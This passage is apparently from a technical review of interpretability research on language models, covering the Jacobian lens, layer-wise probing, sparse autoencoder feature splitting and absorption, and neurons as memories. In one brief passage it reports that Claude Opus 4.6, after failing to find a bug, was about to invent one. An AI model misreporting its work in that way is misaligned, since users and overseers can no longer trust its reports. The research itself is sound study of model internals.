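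The result is good evidence of a representation that does not depend on particular words, but the relation it captures may be simple. The patterns listed in the paper all differ in which earlier positions contain the same token as the last one: only the first in ABBA, only the second in ABAB, and only the third in AABB. A model that recorded only these matches would pass the test without representing the whole pattern.

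Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the middle layers matter for reasoning. They scored each attention head by how the size of its output varied with that of other heads while the model solved maths problems. A head scored high if it and another head jointly carried information that neither carried alone. High-scoring heads were most common in the middle layers. Removing the highest-scoring heads first from Gemma 3 12B reduced accuracy more than removing heads at random, and removing the lowest-scoring heads first reduced it least. But the heads were chosen for their behaviour on maths problems, so the ablation does not show that the model uses its representation of ABBA. The study builds on *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), which argued that models develop internal structures for this kind of rule-like computation.

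Facts involve another kind of relation, such as the one between musicians and their instruments. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work by Hernandez and colleagues, who also used Jacobians, but to compute a separate matrix for each relation. Applying the matrix for "plays the instrument" to the representation of Miles Davis produces "trumpet". This approach represents the relation as a transformation from one concept to another instead of a direction in the activations, so a search for single features could miss it.

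### Emotions

A text can also imply an emotion without naming it. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), another study from Anthropic, describes representations of psychological states such as desperation. Dehaene and Naccache cite it as evidence that emotions in Claude vary continuously in strength, whereas a concept should be either in a workspace or not.

A related example comes from applying the Jacobian lens to Claude Opus 4.6. When the model had failed to find a bug in some code and was about to invent one, "panic" appeared on the list, although the model had written no such word. This is a single observation, and Gurnee and colleagues did not test whether the representation of panic affected the decision.

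An experiment tested how the J-space affects descriptions of experience. Several Claude models described what a person feels in a particular moment, such as opening a letter from someone they haven't heard from in years. When the strongest J-lens vectors were removed from the first third of the relevant layers, the answers remained detailed but read more like a record of events. The same happened when the models described themselves. In stories, the language of experience became rarer but the quality fell only slightly, so the change was not just a general loss of writing ability.

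### What a list of words leaves out

The lens can directly identify only concepts that have their own token. "Prompt injection", the term for hidden instructions in a text that are meant to manipulate a model, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put them together. Qwen has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, and Nanda's group noticed that tokens meaning "what does this mean" often appeared in the lens's output after ambiguous sentences, such as puns and crossword clues. Steering against the corresponding representations made the model miss puns more often, although removing them had little effect. Nanda suspects that models with mostly English vocabularies have similar representations that the lens cannot identify.

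Even a single word may be a poor description. An unrelated token at the top of a list could be noise or the closest match for a concept that has no name, and some lists make no sense to a human reader. Gurnee and colleagues haven't measured how often this happens. The lists from the first third of the model are noisy, and they don't know whether there is nothing to find in those layers or the lens fails there.

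Natural language autoencoders describe an activation in sentences instead of single tokens, so they can express phrases and relations that a ranked list of tokens cannot. They are trained to make the activation reconstructable from the description, so the description has to preserve as much information as possible. But these autoencoders need considerably more compute to train and run, and their descriptions may include details that are not in the activation. Nanda, by contrast, built a usable Jacobian lens from only 25 short prompts. He expects it to be most useful for suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour, which researchers would have to confirm by other means.

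## Whether the levels follow the order of the layers

In a common picture of language models, the early layers handle words and grammar, the middle layers handle meaning, and the last layers handle the output. This picture draws heavily on early work on BERT. If it were strictly true, one could tell how abstract a feature is from its layer alone. Researchers have since tested it by reading properties from each layer, deleting and swapping layers, and comparing the features in different layers.

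### The pipeline in BERT

Language software once processed a sentence in fixed steps. It labelled each word's part of speech, parsed the sentence, picked out names, worked out who did what to whom, and then linked pronouns to what they referred to. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) argued in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* that BERT represents the results of these steps in the same order, from its lower to its upper layers. They trained probes for eight tasks on the larger, 24-layer version of BERT and located each task among the layers in two ways.

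For one measure, the probe received a weighted sum of the vectors from all layers, and training set the weights s₀ to s₂₄, which add up to 1. The average layer by weight is

centre of gravity = 0 × s₀ + 1 × s₁ + … + 24 × s₂₄

For the other, they trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer, and recorded the gain in score Δ from each addition:

expected layer = (1 × Δ₁ + 2 × Δ₂ + … + 24 × Δ₂₄) / (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ₂₄)

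Suppose the probes for a four-layer model score 80% from the embeddings alone, then 90%, 92%, 92% and 95% as we add each layer. The gains are 10, 2, 0 and 3 points, so the expected layer is (10 + 4 + 0 + 12)/15, or about 1.7. A probe on all the layers might still learn weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, starting with the embeddings, which would put its centre of gravity at 2.8.

In BERT, too, the measures disagreed for many tasks, with the largest gains in layers 1–7 and the largest weights in layers 9–20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to examples that a probe can guess from shallow cues. By both measures, parts of speech still came first, followed by phrases, links in the parse tree, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and pronouns. Names had no clear place, because the probes classified many of them correctly at layer 1 but kept improving into the upper layers. For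 two of the semantic tasks, the weights were almost uniform across the layers.

The order also holds only on average. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "Toronto" as a city. The label changed to an organisation, the sports team, after the probes had identified "Toronto" as the thing being "smoked". Here, information about the sentence's meaning came before the correct label for a single word.

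Niu, Lu and Penn disputed the pipeline in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022). According to *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (Liu, Srinivasan and Penn, 2026), their main objection was that a probe may have learned the property on its own, the problem that led Hewitt and Liang to introduce control tasks. If so, a difference between two layers might show only how easily a probe can learn from each.

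### A test without probes

Liu and colleagues tried to recover the pipeline without training any probe. They took one token's vector at a given layer. For every token in the text, they measured the vector's length and its cosine similarity to that first vector, then fitted a straight line to these pairs of numbers. If the similarities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and the lengths are 2, 4 and 6, the line fits perfectly and slopes downwards, which gives a strength of −1. They call a token with a strong downward slope a repelling magnet and one with a strong upward slope an attracting magnet.

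In 100 English paragraphs and five models, from BERT to Llama 3.2 3B, the repelling magnets in the early layers were mostly function words such as "the" and "and". The correlation between a token's strength and its type (function or content word) reached 0.8 in these layers and declined in deeper ones. The terms "repelling" and "attracting" describe a correlation rather than a force. Having short vectors that point in similar directions would be enough for function words to count as repelling.

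Liu and colleagues set the strong magnets to zero in versions of BERT trained for particular tasks. For comparison, they instead set the same number of random vectors to zero. The table gives the resulting accuracy in per cent.

| Layer | Magnets removed | Parts of speech: magnets / random | Sentiment: magnets / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | repelling | 6.8 / 74.0 | 61.1 / 77.9 |
| 3 | repelling | 42.7 / 85.8 | 81.8 / 89.6 |
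| 10 | attracting | 94.9 / 94.9 | 85.1 / 91.7 |
| 12 | attracting | 90.2 / 92.9 | 69.6 / 90.4 |

The early magnets matter most for grammar and the late ones for sentiment, as the pipeline would predict. But sentiment also suffered badly at layer 1, given that guessing between positive and negative would be right about half the time. The kind of token tested also changed with the layer. The early magnets were mostly function words, which help to identify the parts of speech around them, while the late magnets in the sentiment model included words such as "stunning". The results may therefore show which words each task needs, regardless of the layer. At layer 10, the accuracy was 94.9% in both columns, which suggests that the part-of-speech model had few attracting magnets to remove there.

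### Deleting and swapping layers

In a strict pipeline, each step needs the finished result of the one before it, so swapping two steps should ruin the outcome. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested this on four GPT-2 and four Pythia models by either deleting a layer, so that the residual stream passed straight to the next one, or swapping two neighbouring layers. The models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy, and swapping did less harm than deleting.

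The exceptions were at the ends of the network. Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic in every model, and so was swapping the last two layers in the Pythia models, though not in GPT-2. Between the ends, the exact order of neighbouring layers doesn't seem to matter much. This is evidence against a strict pipeline in the middle of the network, but there could still be a gradual trend over many layers.

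Lad and colleagues propose such a trend, in four stages:

| Stage | What the layers do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | attention goes mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | build features from the context | probes improve, but the next token is not yet readable |
| Prediction ensembling | turn features into candidates for the next token | prediction neurons become common |
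| Residual sharpening | remove leftover features and adjust the candidates | suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons |

Neurons can be classified by their direct effect on the score of each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the vector that a neuron adds to the residual stream by the matrix that produces the next-token scores gives this effect. A prediction neuron strongly raises the scores of a few tokens and hardly affects the rest, while a suppression neuron strongly lowers a few. Across 11 models, including three from Microsoft's Phi family, prediction neurons appeared around the midpoint and were most common about 85% of the way through the layers. Suppression neurons were most common in the last few layers.

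Results from the logit lens matched this pattern. In the first half of the network, the prediction decoded from the residual stream hardly approached the final one. It began to converge where prediction neurons became common. In some Pythia models, the prediction became less certain again in the last layers, so the suppression neurons there may also correct overconfidence.

Lad and colleagues call the third stage ensembling because many neurons seem to contribute to each prediction. They trained probes on neuron activations to predict whether the next token would end a word in "-ing". Probes on several neurons did better than probes on one, and probes on enough prediction neurons beat the model's own accuracy. That comparison favours the probes, because they only had to choose between two options, while the model chooses from its whole vocabulary.

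The evidence is stronger for the two ends of this sequence than for a rise in abstraction between them. Lad and colleagues did not measure how abstract the second stage's features are, but relied on earlier work. They also warn that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy, that stages can overlap, and that some kinds of token may follow a different course.

### Grammar that fades and returns

In some of that earlier work, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024, *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*) trained a dictionary on the attention output of each of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers. Because they joined the outputs of a layer's 12 heads end to end, each feature direction consists of 12 parts, one for each head. A head's share of a feature is the length of its part divided by the sum of the lengths of all 12. If one head's part has length 3, another's has length 1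 and the rest are zero, the two heads' shares are 75% and 25%. For each of the model's 144 heads, they examined the ten features in which that head had its largest shares.

Abstraction rose and then fell across the layers. In layers 0–3, the features were mainly for single tokens and pairs of tokens. Layers 4–9 had more complex features, such as those for families of related verbs, phrases that give reasons, and relations of time and distance. Layers 10 and 11 still had some complex features, for example for counterfactual statements, but the last layer mostly had features for grammatical adjustments and for completing pairs of tokens.

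There were exceptions in both directions. Some features in layers 0–3 tracked context over long distances, and one head in layer 10 copied digits and completed web addresses. The researchers also relied on their own interpretations to classify the features, and they found later features harder to interpret. In samples of 30 features per layer, they could interpret 97% in layer 0, but only 60% in layer 8 and 63% in layer 11. A feature they couldn't interpret might be very abstract or have no clear meaning.

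Programming languages allow a more systematic test, because a parser can determine a program's grammar exactly. In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, Yin, Gu and Shen (2025) studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B on programs in five languages. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to predict a token's place in the program's grammar, such as a function definition or a loop. The probes' accuracy was highest in the earliest layers, fell to a minimum at layer 9 in Llama and layer 36 in Qwen, and rose again towards the end.

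Yin and colleagues also averaged the vectors of all the tokens in each program and compared these averages between programs that do the same thing. Some pairs differed only in variable names, and others solved the same problem in different languages. The similarity was at or near its highest in layers 8–15 of Llama and 31–43 of Qwen. They call these the concept layers because programs with the same function have similar vectors there, and the programs' grammar is hard to read from those vectors.

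The low similarity to surface form is clearer than the high similarity of meaning, because early layers also showed fairly high similarity and the method does not subtract the similarity between unrelated programs, which can change from layer to layer. Yin and colleagues attribute the return of grammar to the need to write valid code, but their probe predicts the role of the current token, while the output concerns the next one. The return could come from information about the next token that also indicates the current token's role. Either way, a grammatical feature near the end of a network can be part of preparing the output rather than analysing the input.

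### One peak or two

If abstraction rises and falls across the layers, it may be highest in a particular group of them. One way to look for such a group without choosing a task is to measure intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which a set of vectors varies. A crumpled sheet of paper occupies three dimensions, but a position on its surface needs only two coordinates, so its intrinsic dimension is two. To estimate intrinsic dimension, one can count the neighbours within a small radius of a point, then double the radius and count again. The count doubles on a line, quadruples on a sheet, and in general grows by a factor of 2ᵈ, where d is the intrinsic dimension.

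Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, found a distinct phase of high intrinsic dimension across five language models and three sets of text. They describe the vectors in this phase as the first full linguistic abstraction of the input and the first to work well for other tasks. Vectors from this phase in one model could also predict those in another. Models in which the phase began earlier were better at predicting text.

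Earlier research had shown that activations from a model's intermediate layers predict people's brain responses to language better than those from its output layers. In *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, Cheng and Antonello (2024) found that the layers that predict these responses well also tend to have high intrinsic dimension. They propose that a model first composes the meaning of the input, and that this phase takes up fewer layers as training continues. The layer at which meaning becomes available would then depend on how long the model has trained, even if its design stays the same.

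However, intrinsic dimension describes a whole layer and doesn't show which properties the vectors represent. *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* (Bogdan, 2025) tests for specific kinds of meaning at each of the 28 layers of Llama 3.2 3B. It uses a simple classifier or regression to detect whether an object has some property, whether two objects are related, or whether four objects form a valid analogy.

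| What the text contains | Example | Layers where it was easiest to detect |
|---|---|---|
| One object | "An apple" (is it edible?) | 2–7 |
| Two objects | "A church and organ" | 8–12 |
| Four objects | "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken" | 10–15 |

In the hardest version of the analogy test, the invalid examples swapped the last two objects, as in "Like a seed and a tree, a chicken and an egg". Each half still contains a related pair, so the error can be found only by comparing the two halves. The order of the peaks fits a hierarchy, although the peaks for pairs and analogies were close together.

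Bogdan then added about 100 words of unrelated filler after each text and read the activations at the last word. The classifiers still worked better than chance, but they now performed best at deeper layers. They were detecting the same simple properties and relations, so the shift reflected distance in the text rather than greater abstraction.

Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, did not show a steady order. Detection of relations and analogies peaked in layers 12–16, fell, and peaked again in layers 25–33. The double peak was clearest in what the attention and feed-forward parts *added* to the residual stream. The second peak, at 31–41% of total depth, is close to the small model's only peak for relations (29–43%), so the earlier peak is the unusual one. Bogdan suggests that large models may contain more than one hierarchy and attributes the difference to scale. The effect of scale is hard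 to establish from only two models, particularly because the larger one had also been trained to follow instructions.

### The same feature at different layers

These results describe what is typical of a layer. Depth can measure a single feature's level only if each feature also has a fixed place among the layers. Ordinary dictionaries cannot show this directly, because each covers one layer and numbers its features separately. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a single autoencoder on the residual stream from every layer of small Pythia models, treating each layer's vector as a separate example.

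They expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on, since the residual stream carries information forward. Instead, a feature was usually active at only one layer for any given token, but the layer differed from token to token. They measured this with the variance of the layer at which a feature is active. If a feature is active only at layer 2 on one token and only at layer 4 on another, the variance is 0 for each token alone. For both tokens together, the mean layer is 3 and the variance is 1.

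Lawson and colleagues calculated the variance in the layers where each feature was active, over 10 million tokens. On average, it was 54–86% of the variance for all features together, depending on the model. The figure would be 0% if each feature were active at only one layer, and 100% if knowing the feature didn't help predict the layer. For a single token, a feature's variance was only about 1% of its variance over all tokens. The spread across layers was larger in the larger models.

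Lawson and colleagues did not establish why the layer varies. One possible reason is that words with more pieces take more layers to assemble, so features for their meanings could only appear later.

Part of the spread may also come from the method. The autoencoder keeps only the 32 strongest features at each layer, so a feature can disappear because others have become stronger. The same direction may also mean different things in early and later layers. When Lawson and colleagues applied the tuned lens to make the layers more comparable, the 54–86% fell to around 40% across dictionaries of different sizes, which is still far from each feature having a fixed layer.

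### Depth as a guide to abstraction

Depth is the best guide to a feature's level of abstraction at the very start of a network, before attention has brought in much of the context. The middle layers are a sensible place to look for abstract features, as Templeton and colleagues did in Claude 3 Sonnet. Gurnee and colleagues found unstated concepts in Claude in the layers from 38% to 92% of the way through, which also supports this choice.

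The "middle" layers are at different relative depths in different models. The layer where grammar was hardest to read was 28% of the way through Llama 3.1 8B, but 56% of the way through Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. Low-level features can also persist beyond the early layers, as Cho and colleagues' single-token features in Gemma 2 2B show. Deeper layers tend to use context from further back in the text, but what they carry from there can be a simple fact, as Bogdan's filler experiment shows.

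A feature's layer can therefore indicate how likely the feature is to be abstract, but not whether it is.

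## How the training of a dictionary decides which levels it finds

Many of the features described so far come from sparse autoencoders. The people who train one choose how many features it has, how many can be active at once and what it has to reconstruct, and these choices affect which features end up in the dictionary. Cho and colleagues, for example, got different results for the same token in the same layer of the same model, depending on who had trained the dictionary. General features are especially sensitive to these choices because training often rewards replacing them with narrower ones.

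### Splitting

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, one feature often splits into several. A feature for mathematics might split into one for algebra and one for geometry. Bricken and colleagues, who first described this feature splitting, found a feature for base64, which represents computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, it split into three, for letters, digits and encoded text. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a simpler case in one of the GemmaScope dictionaries, which had separate features for tokens starting with "l" and with "L".

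Splitting can make a general feature disappear from a dictionary, even if each of the new features is easy to read. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a feature for punctuation marks that splits into features for full stops, commas and question marks. The direction for "punctuation mark" then remains only as a part of each narrower direction. Someone counting the features would find three specific ones and no general one, even if the model still used the general property.

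### Absorption

Sometimes a general feature remains in the dictionary but stops responding to some of its cases. Chanin and colleagues found this with a spelling task. They showed Gemma 2 2B examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and had it complete the same sentence for another word. They also trained a linear probe for each letter and looked for the dictionary feature that best matched each probe.

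In one dictionary for layer 3, feature 6510 seemed to detect tokens that start with "S". Its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of "S" tokens that it detects, was 0.81 out of 1. But it was inactive on "short", which a probe classified correctly and the model could spell. Feature 1085, which responds to forms of the word "short", was active instead.

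For the word "short", the narrow feature 1085 had absorbed the general "starts with S" feature, 6510. Removing feature 1085 reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than removing any other feature did. When the researchers first took the "starts with S" direction out of feature 1085, removing the rest of it had no significant effect. Feature 1085 is only about a fifth as closely aligned with that direction as feature 6510, but it was about five times as active on "short", so it contributed a similar amount of the direction.

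Training favours this because it makes the activations sparser. Let p be the direction for starting with "S" and q the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. If each property is present at strength 1, the activation at "short" is p + q. There are two ways to reconstruct it exactly:

| Features in the dictionary | Reconstruction of "short" | Active features | Sparsity penalty (total activation) |
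|---|---|---|---|
| "starts with S" and "short" kept separate | 1 × p + 1 × q | 2 | 2 |
| "short" merged with "starts with S" | 1.41 × (p + q)/1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |

The dictionary still needs a feature for p to represent other words with "S", but that feature has to stay off at "short". Its encoder can do this by taking the dot product of the activation with p − q, which gives 1 for p alone and 0 for p + q. A TopK autoencoder has no sparsity penalty to lower, but merging p and q frees a slot for another feature, which can reduce the reconstruction error.

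Chanin and colleagues confirmed the explanation in a toy example with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. The researchers then made one feature, present in 5% of the examples, appear only together with another, present in 25%. Keeping the two separate would take an average of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 active features per example. Absorption takes only 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25, and the autoencoder learned to do this.

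They found absorption in every real dictionary they tested, including their own for small Qwen and Llama models. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features per token. Their figures are probably too low, because they counted a case only if the general feature was inactive and a single other feature had by far the largest effect. They also could not measure absorption after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has moved the information about the letter to another position.

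Absorption affects features for word meaning as well as those for low-level properties such as spelling. Bussmann and colleagues trained dictionaries of different sizes on a small model of children's stories. In the dictionary with 300 features, one feature was active on female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In the dictionary with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature was not active on "Lily", which had its own feature. Someone who relied on the general feature might wrongly conclude that the model did not treat Lily as a female name.

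### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues designed the Matryoshka autoencoder, named after the Russian nesting dolls, to prevent this. Its features have a fixed order, and the first m of them must reconstruct the activation without help from the rest. In the notation used earlier for the basic autoencoder:

x̂ₘ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + c

Loss = sum of ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² over m = 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536

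A standard extra term, left out here, reactivates features that have stopped being active. This version limits the average number of active features per token instead of using a sparsity penalty.

Suppose that "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 features and "short" is among the last. At the word "short", the smallest dictionary can use p, the direction for "starts with S", but not q, the direction for "short". The squared error is 1 if the general feature is on, because only q is missing, and 2 if it is off, because both are missing. The full dictionary can reconstruct the activation exactly in either case. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the loss for every nested dictionary that contains the general feature but not the narrow one. The smallest dictionary has few features, so it does best with ones that are useful on many different tokens.

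The table compares the Matryoshka dictionary with an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary of the same size for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Both have 40 active features per token on average.

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate in the first-letter task | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed for one first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Matryoshka dictionaries reconstruct activations slightly worse and take about 50% longer to train. With more active features per token, feeding the reconstructed activations back into the model harmed its predictions no more than with BatchTopK. In the model of children's stories, a Matryoshka dictionary with 25,000 features had a feature for female names without the gaps, and separate features for "Lily" and "Sue". Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence on absorption comes mainly from first letters, and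 that most of their tests used one language model.

However, nesting preserves general features whether or not they are abstract. A "noun" feature applies to many tokens and helps to reconstruct all of them, so training favours including it in a small dictionary. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a Matryoshka dictionary on Pythia-160m and ploted its activations on exam questions. The activations clustered clearly by part of speech but hardly by the subject of the question.

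### Building the hierarchy into the design

A Matryoshka dictionary doesn't record which narrow feature belongs to which general one. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds this relationship into the autoencoder. Every general feature has its own small dictionary of 16 or 64 narrower features. The autoencoder uses this dictionary only when the general feature is active, and then uses at most one feature from it. The design is based on earlier evidence that language models represent "corgi" as the sum of "dog" and whatever distinguishes corgis from other dogs.

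Write x̂ for the full reconstruction and g for the part that comes from the general features alone. Apart from two small penalties, the loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + 0.1 ‖x − g‖²

The second term stops the general features from serving only as switches for the narrow ones. A narrow feature for corgis that belongs to "dog" can be active only when "dog" is, so it cannot absorb "dog" the way "short" absorbed "starts with S". Another general feature could still absorb "dog", which may be why the design reduced absorption without eliminating it.

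On layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, the hierarchical dictionary also reconstructed activations better than an ordinary TopK dictionary, with little extra computation. This is partly because it has more features, with 16 narrow ones for each general one.

Muchane and colleagues also tested whether the features carried over between languages. They compared the eight most active features at the end of an English text with those at the end of its translation. An English text and its French translation shared an average of 3.8 of the eight, compared with 3.1 in the ordinary dictionary. The improvement was similar for the other five pairs of languages.

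The hierarchies mix levels of abstraction. One general feature covers marriage, including the Hindi word "shaadi", and has narrower features for divorce and engagement. Another covers airports, but one of its narrower features just detects the token "airport". In a text about the creator of the Smurfs, the autoencoder used a narrow feature for the token "Pey" and a general feature that also concerns the form of the word, covering words that sound like "pay".

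### Training on one token at a time

An ordinary sparse autoencoder treats every token position as a separate example. In a passage about plant biology, the subject stays the same while the words, their grammatical forms and the punctuation keep changing. The autoencoder has to reconstruct these details at each position, and because only a limited number of features can be active at once, features for the details compete with features for the subject. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this is why dictionaries contain so many features like one in GemmaScope for "The" at the start of a sentence.

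Their temporal autoencoder reserves the first 20% of its features for properties that persist. As in a Matryoshka dictionary, these features must reconstruct the activation as well as they can by themselves. An additional loss term rewards them for being similarly active on neighbouring tokens. Let zᵢ be their activations at one token, yᵢ their activations at the token before it, and s the cosine similarity. For a batch of such pairs from different texts, the term for pair i is

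−ln [ exp s(zᵢ, yᵢ) / (exp s(zᵢ, y₁) + exp s(zᵢ, y₂) + …) ]

with a matching term in the other direction. Suppose the batch contains two pairs, and zᵢ has a similarity of 0.9 to its own neighbour and 0.1 to the token from the other text. The fraction is then 0.69 and the loss 0.37. If the features had the same activations on all text, both similarities would be 1, the fraction would be 0.5 and the loss would rise to 0.69. The features therefore have to stay stable within a text but differ between texts.

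In Gemma 2 2B, the temporal dictionary explained 75% of the variance, compared with 76% for BatchTopK. Its persistent features changed less abruptly from token to token than the first 20% of a Matryoshka dictionary, with the largest jump scoring 0.10 on average, compared with 0.15 for Matryoshka. Probes on the temporal dictionary were better at identifying the subject of an exam question, such as European history, and about as good at identifying parts of speech.

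Bhalla and colleagues shifted this balance by changing the training. In Pythia-160m, they compared each token with a random earlier one, up to about 25 tokens back, instead of its immediate neighbour. Probes on five features then became 11 percentage points better at identifying which question a token came from, but 10 points worse at identifying its part of speech and 2 points worse at identifying the question's subject.

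Persistence is only a rough guide to meaning. A feature for Arabic script would stay active throughout an Arabic text, although it depends only on the characters. A judgement that a line of code contains an error might be relevant for just a few tokens. The method is therefore better suited to finding topics than abstract features in general.

### Training on whole passages

Wang and colleagues went further and gave the autoencoder a whole passage at once. Their chunk-level autoencoders average the model's activations over 32 to 512 neighbouring tokens before encoding them. If a property is present at strength 1 on one token out of 128, its strength in the average is only 1/128. A topic present at strength 1 on every token keeps its full strength. The researchers trained three versions:

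- **Mean-Chunk** reconstructs the average activation of the passage it receives.
- **Cross-Chunk** predicts the average activation of a neighbouring passage from the same document. The language model processes the two passages separately, so details of wording help only if they also occur in the neighbour.
- **Joint-Chunk** does both, using only half of its features for the neighbouring passage.

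They trained these and two token-level dictionaries on the same billion tokens and the same layer of Qwen3.5-9B, with 65,536 features in each. A language model then judged the features of each dictionary, as in the census described earlier. The share of high-level features was 34.8% in the Mean-Chunk dictionary, about twice the 17.2% in the BatchTopK dictionary.

The other 65% of the Mean-Chunk features include some with no clear interpretation, so the census doesn't show that they all detect wording. The temporal dictionary, at 16.8%, did no better than BatchTopK. The temporal loss term applies to only a fifth of that dictionary's features, so a sample from the whole dictionary may be a poor test of the term's effect.

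The chunk-level features also depended less on particular words. After the researchers rewrote passages about backtracking to remove words such as "wait", the Mean-Chunk feature still detected 66% of them, while the features from both token-level dictionaries detected fewer than 5%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the rewriting removed the words that activated the token-level features. On the original passages, the temporal dictionary detected reasoning best.

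Cross-Chunk was the best at matching passages that came from the same document but shared few words. It ranked the correct passage in the top five of 749 candidates 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the temporal dictionary.

But a chunk-level dictionary produces one set of activations for the whole passage, so it cannot show which word is plural or at which token a judgement appears. Someone studying subject-verb agreement would still need a token-level dictionary.

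### No canonical set of features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether all these dictionaries are imperfect views of the same underlying list of features, which a large enough dictionary would contain. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that none of its features can be broken down further.

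"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests for completeness by comparing dictionaries of different sizes, from 768 to 98,304 features, for the same layer of GPT-2 Small. It adds features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measures the reconstruction error. A feature that lowers the error supplies information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already covered that information, which is then counted twice. Because testing every combination would have taken too long, the paper classifies features as new if their cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary is below 0.7. Adding these features mostly lowered the error.

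According to Bussmann and colleagues, only a third of the features were new when the dictionary doubled in size. The others represented information similar to that in the smaller dictionary, but with fewer active features. Smaller dictionaries are therefore incomplete, but most of a larger one divides the same material differently.

Some features in the larger dictionaries resembled several features in a smaller one and seemed to be combinations of them. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of objects that have one of three colours and one of three shapes. A small dictionary can represent them with six features, but two must be active to represent a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, so only one has to be active for each object. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the larger set.

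"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether a language model's features can be divided into smaller ones by training a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. The second autoencoder split a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". These parts resembled features from smaller dictionaries. The result shows that the Einstein feature can be divided, but not that the model builds its representation of Einstein from these parts. The second autoencoder also favours sparse descriptions, so its parts aren't necessarily the basic ones.

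Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist at all. They recommend trying dictionaries of several sizes and choosing whichever suits the task.

This makes it difficult to say how many features a model has at each level. In the example with colours and shapes, all six features in the small dictionary are general and none of the nine in the large one are, although the model is the same. In the census by Wang and colleagues, the share of high-level features doubled when only the training of the dictionary changed. A figure such as 17.2% therefore describes one dictionary rather than the model.

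Comparisons between layers are safer if the dictionaries have the same design, size and sparsity, as long as training distorts every layer to a similar degree. Chanin and colleagues saw no obvious pattern in absorption across the layers they could measure, which is weak evidence that the distortion is similar, but they tested only features for the first letters of words.

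## Single neurons that respond to both word fragments and ideas

A language model's neurons are fixed once it is trained, whereas sparse autoencoders can divide the same activations in many different ways. But researchers largely turned away from neurons in 2023 because most of them seemed to respond to unrelated things. Three publications from October and November 2026 argue that this view was too pessimistic. One of them also proposes that a neuron can start out responding to a word fragment and later come to respond to an idea as well.

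### Neurons as memories

An influential account of what neurons do came from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They call the weights with which a neuron reads the residual stream its key, k, and the fixed vector it adds back its value, v. For an input vector x, the output of the layer is, apart from a constant,

ReLU(x·k₁) v₁ + ReLU(x·k₂) v₂ + …

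If x·k₁ is 2 and x·k₂ is −1, the first neuron adds 2v₁ and the second adds nothing.

To find out what the keys match, Geva and colleagues took ten from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each key, a graduate student looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25 pieces of text that activated it most. Patterns could be shallow, such as a recurring phrase, or semantic, such as a recurring topic. Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1–9, and semantic ones were more common in layers 10–16. One key in layer 1 matched text ending in "substitutes", and one in layer 16 matched text about television shows. In a larger sample of 1,600 keys, removing the last token from the text reduced the activation less in the upper layers than in the lower ones.

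The values also differed between layers. Geva and colleagues found the token that each value promotes most, and checked whether it came next in the text that most strongly activated the corresponding key. In layers 1–10 it almost never did. After layer 10 the rate rose to 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance.

This order has exceptions, as it does for dictionary features. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) reports hundreds of neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small that respond to high-level properties of the surrounding text. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, which probed seven models for more than 100 features, found that early layers represent many features with combinations of neurons, while middle layers seem to have dedicated neurons for features of the context.

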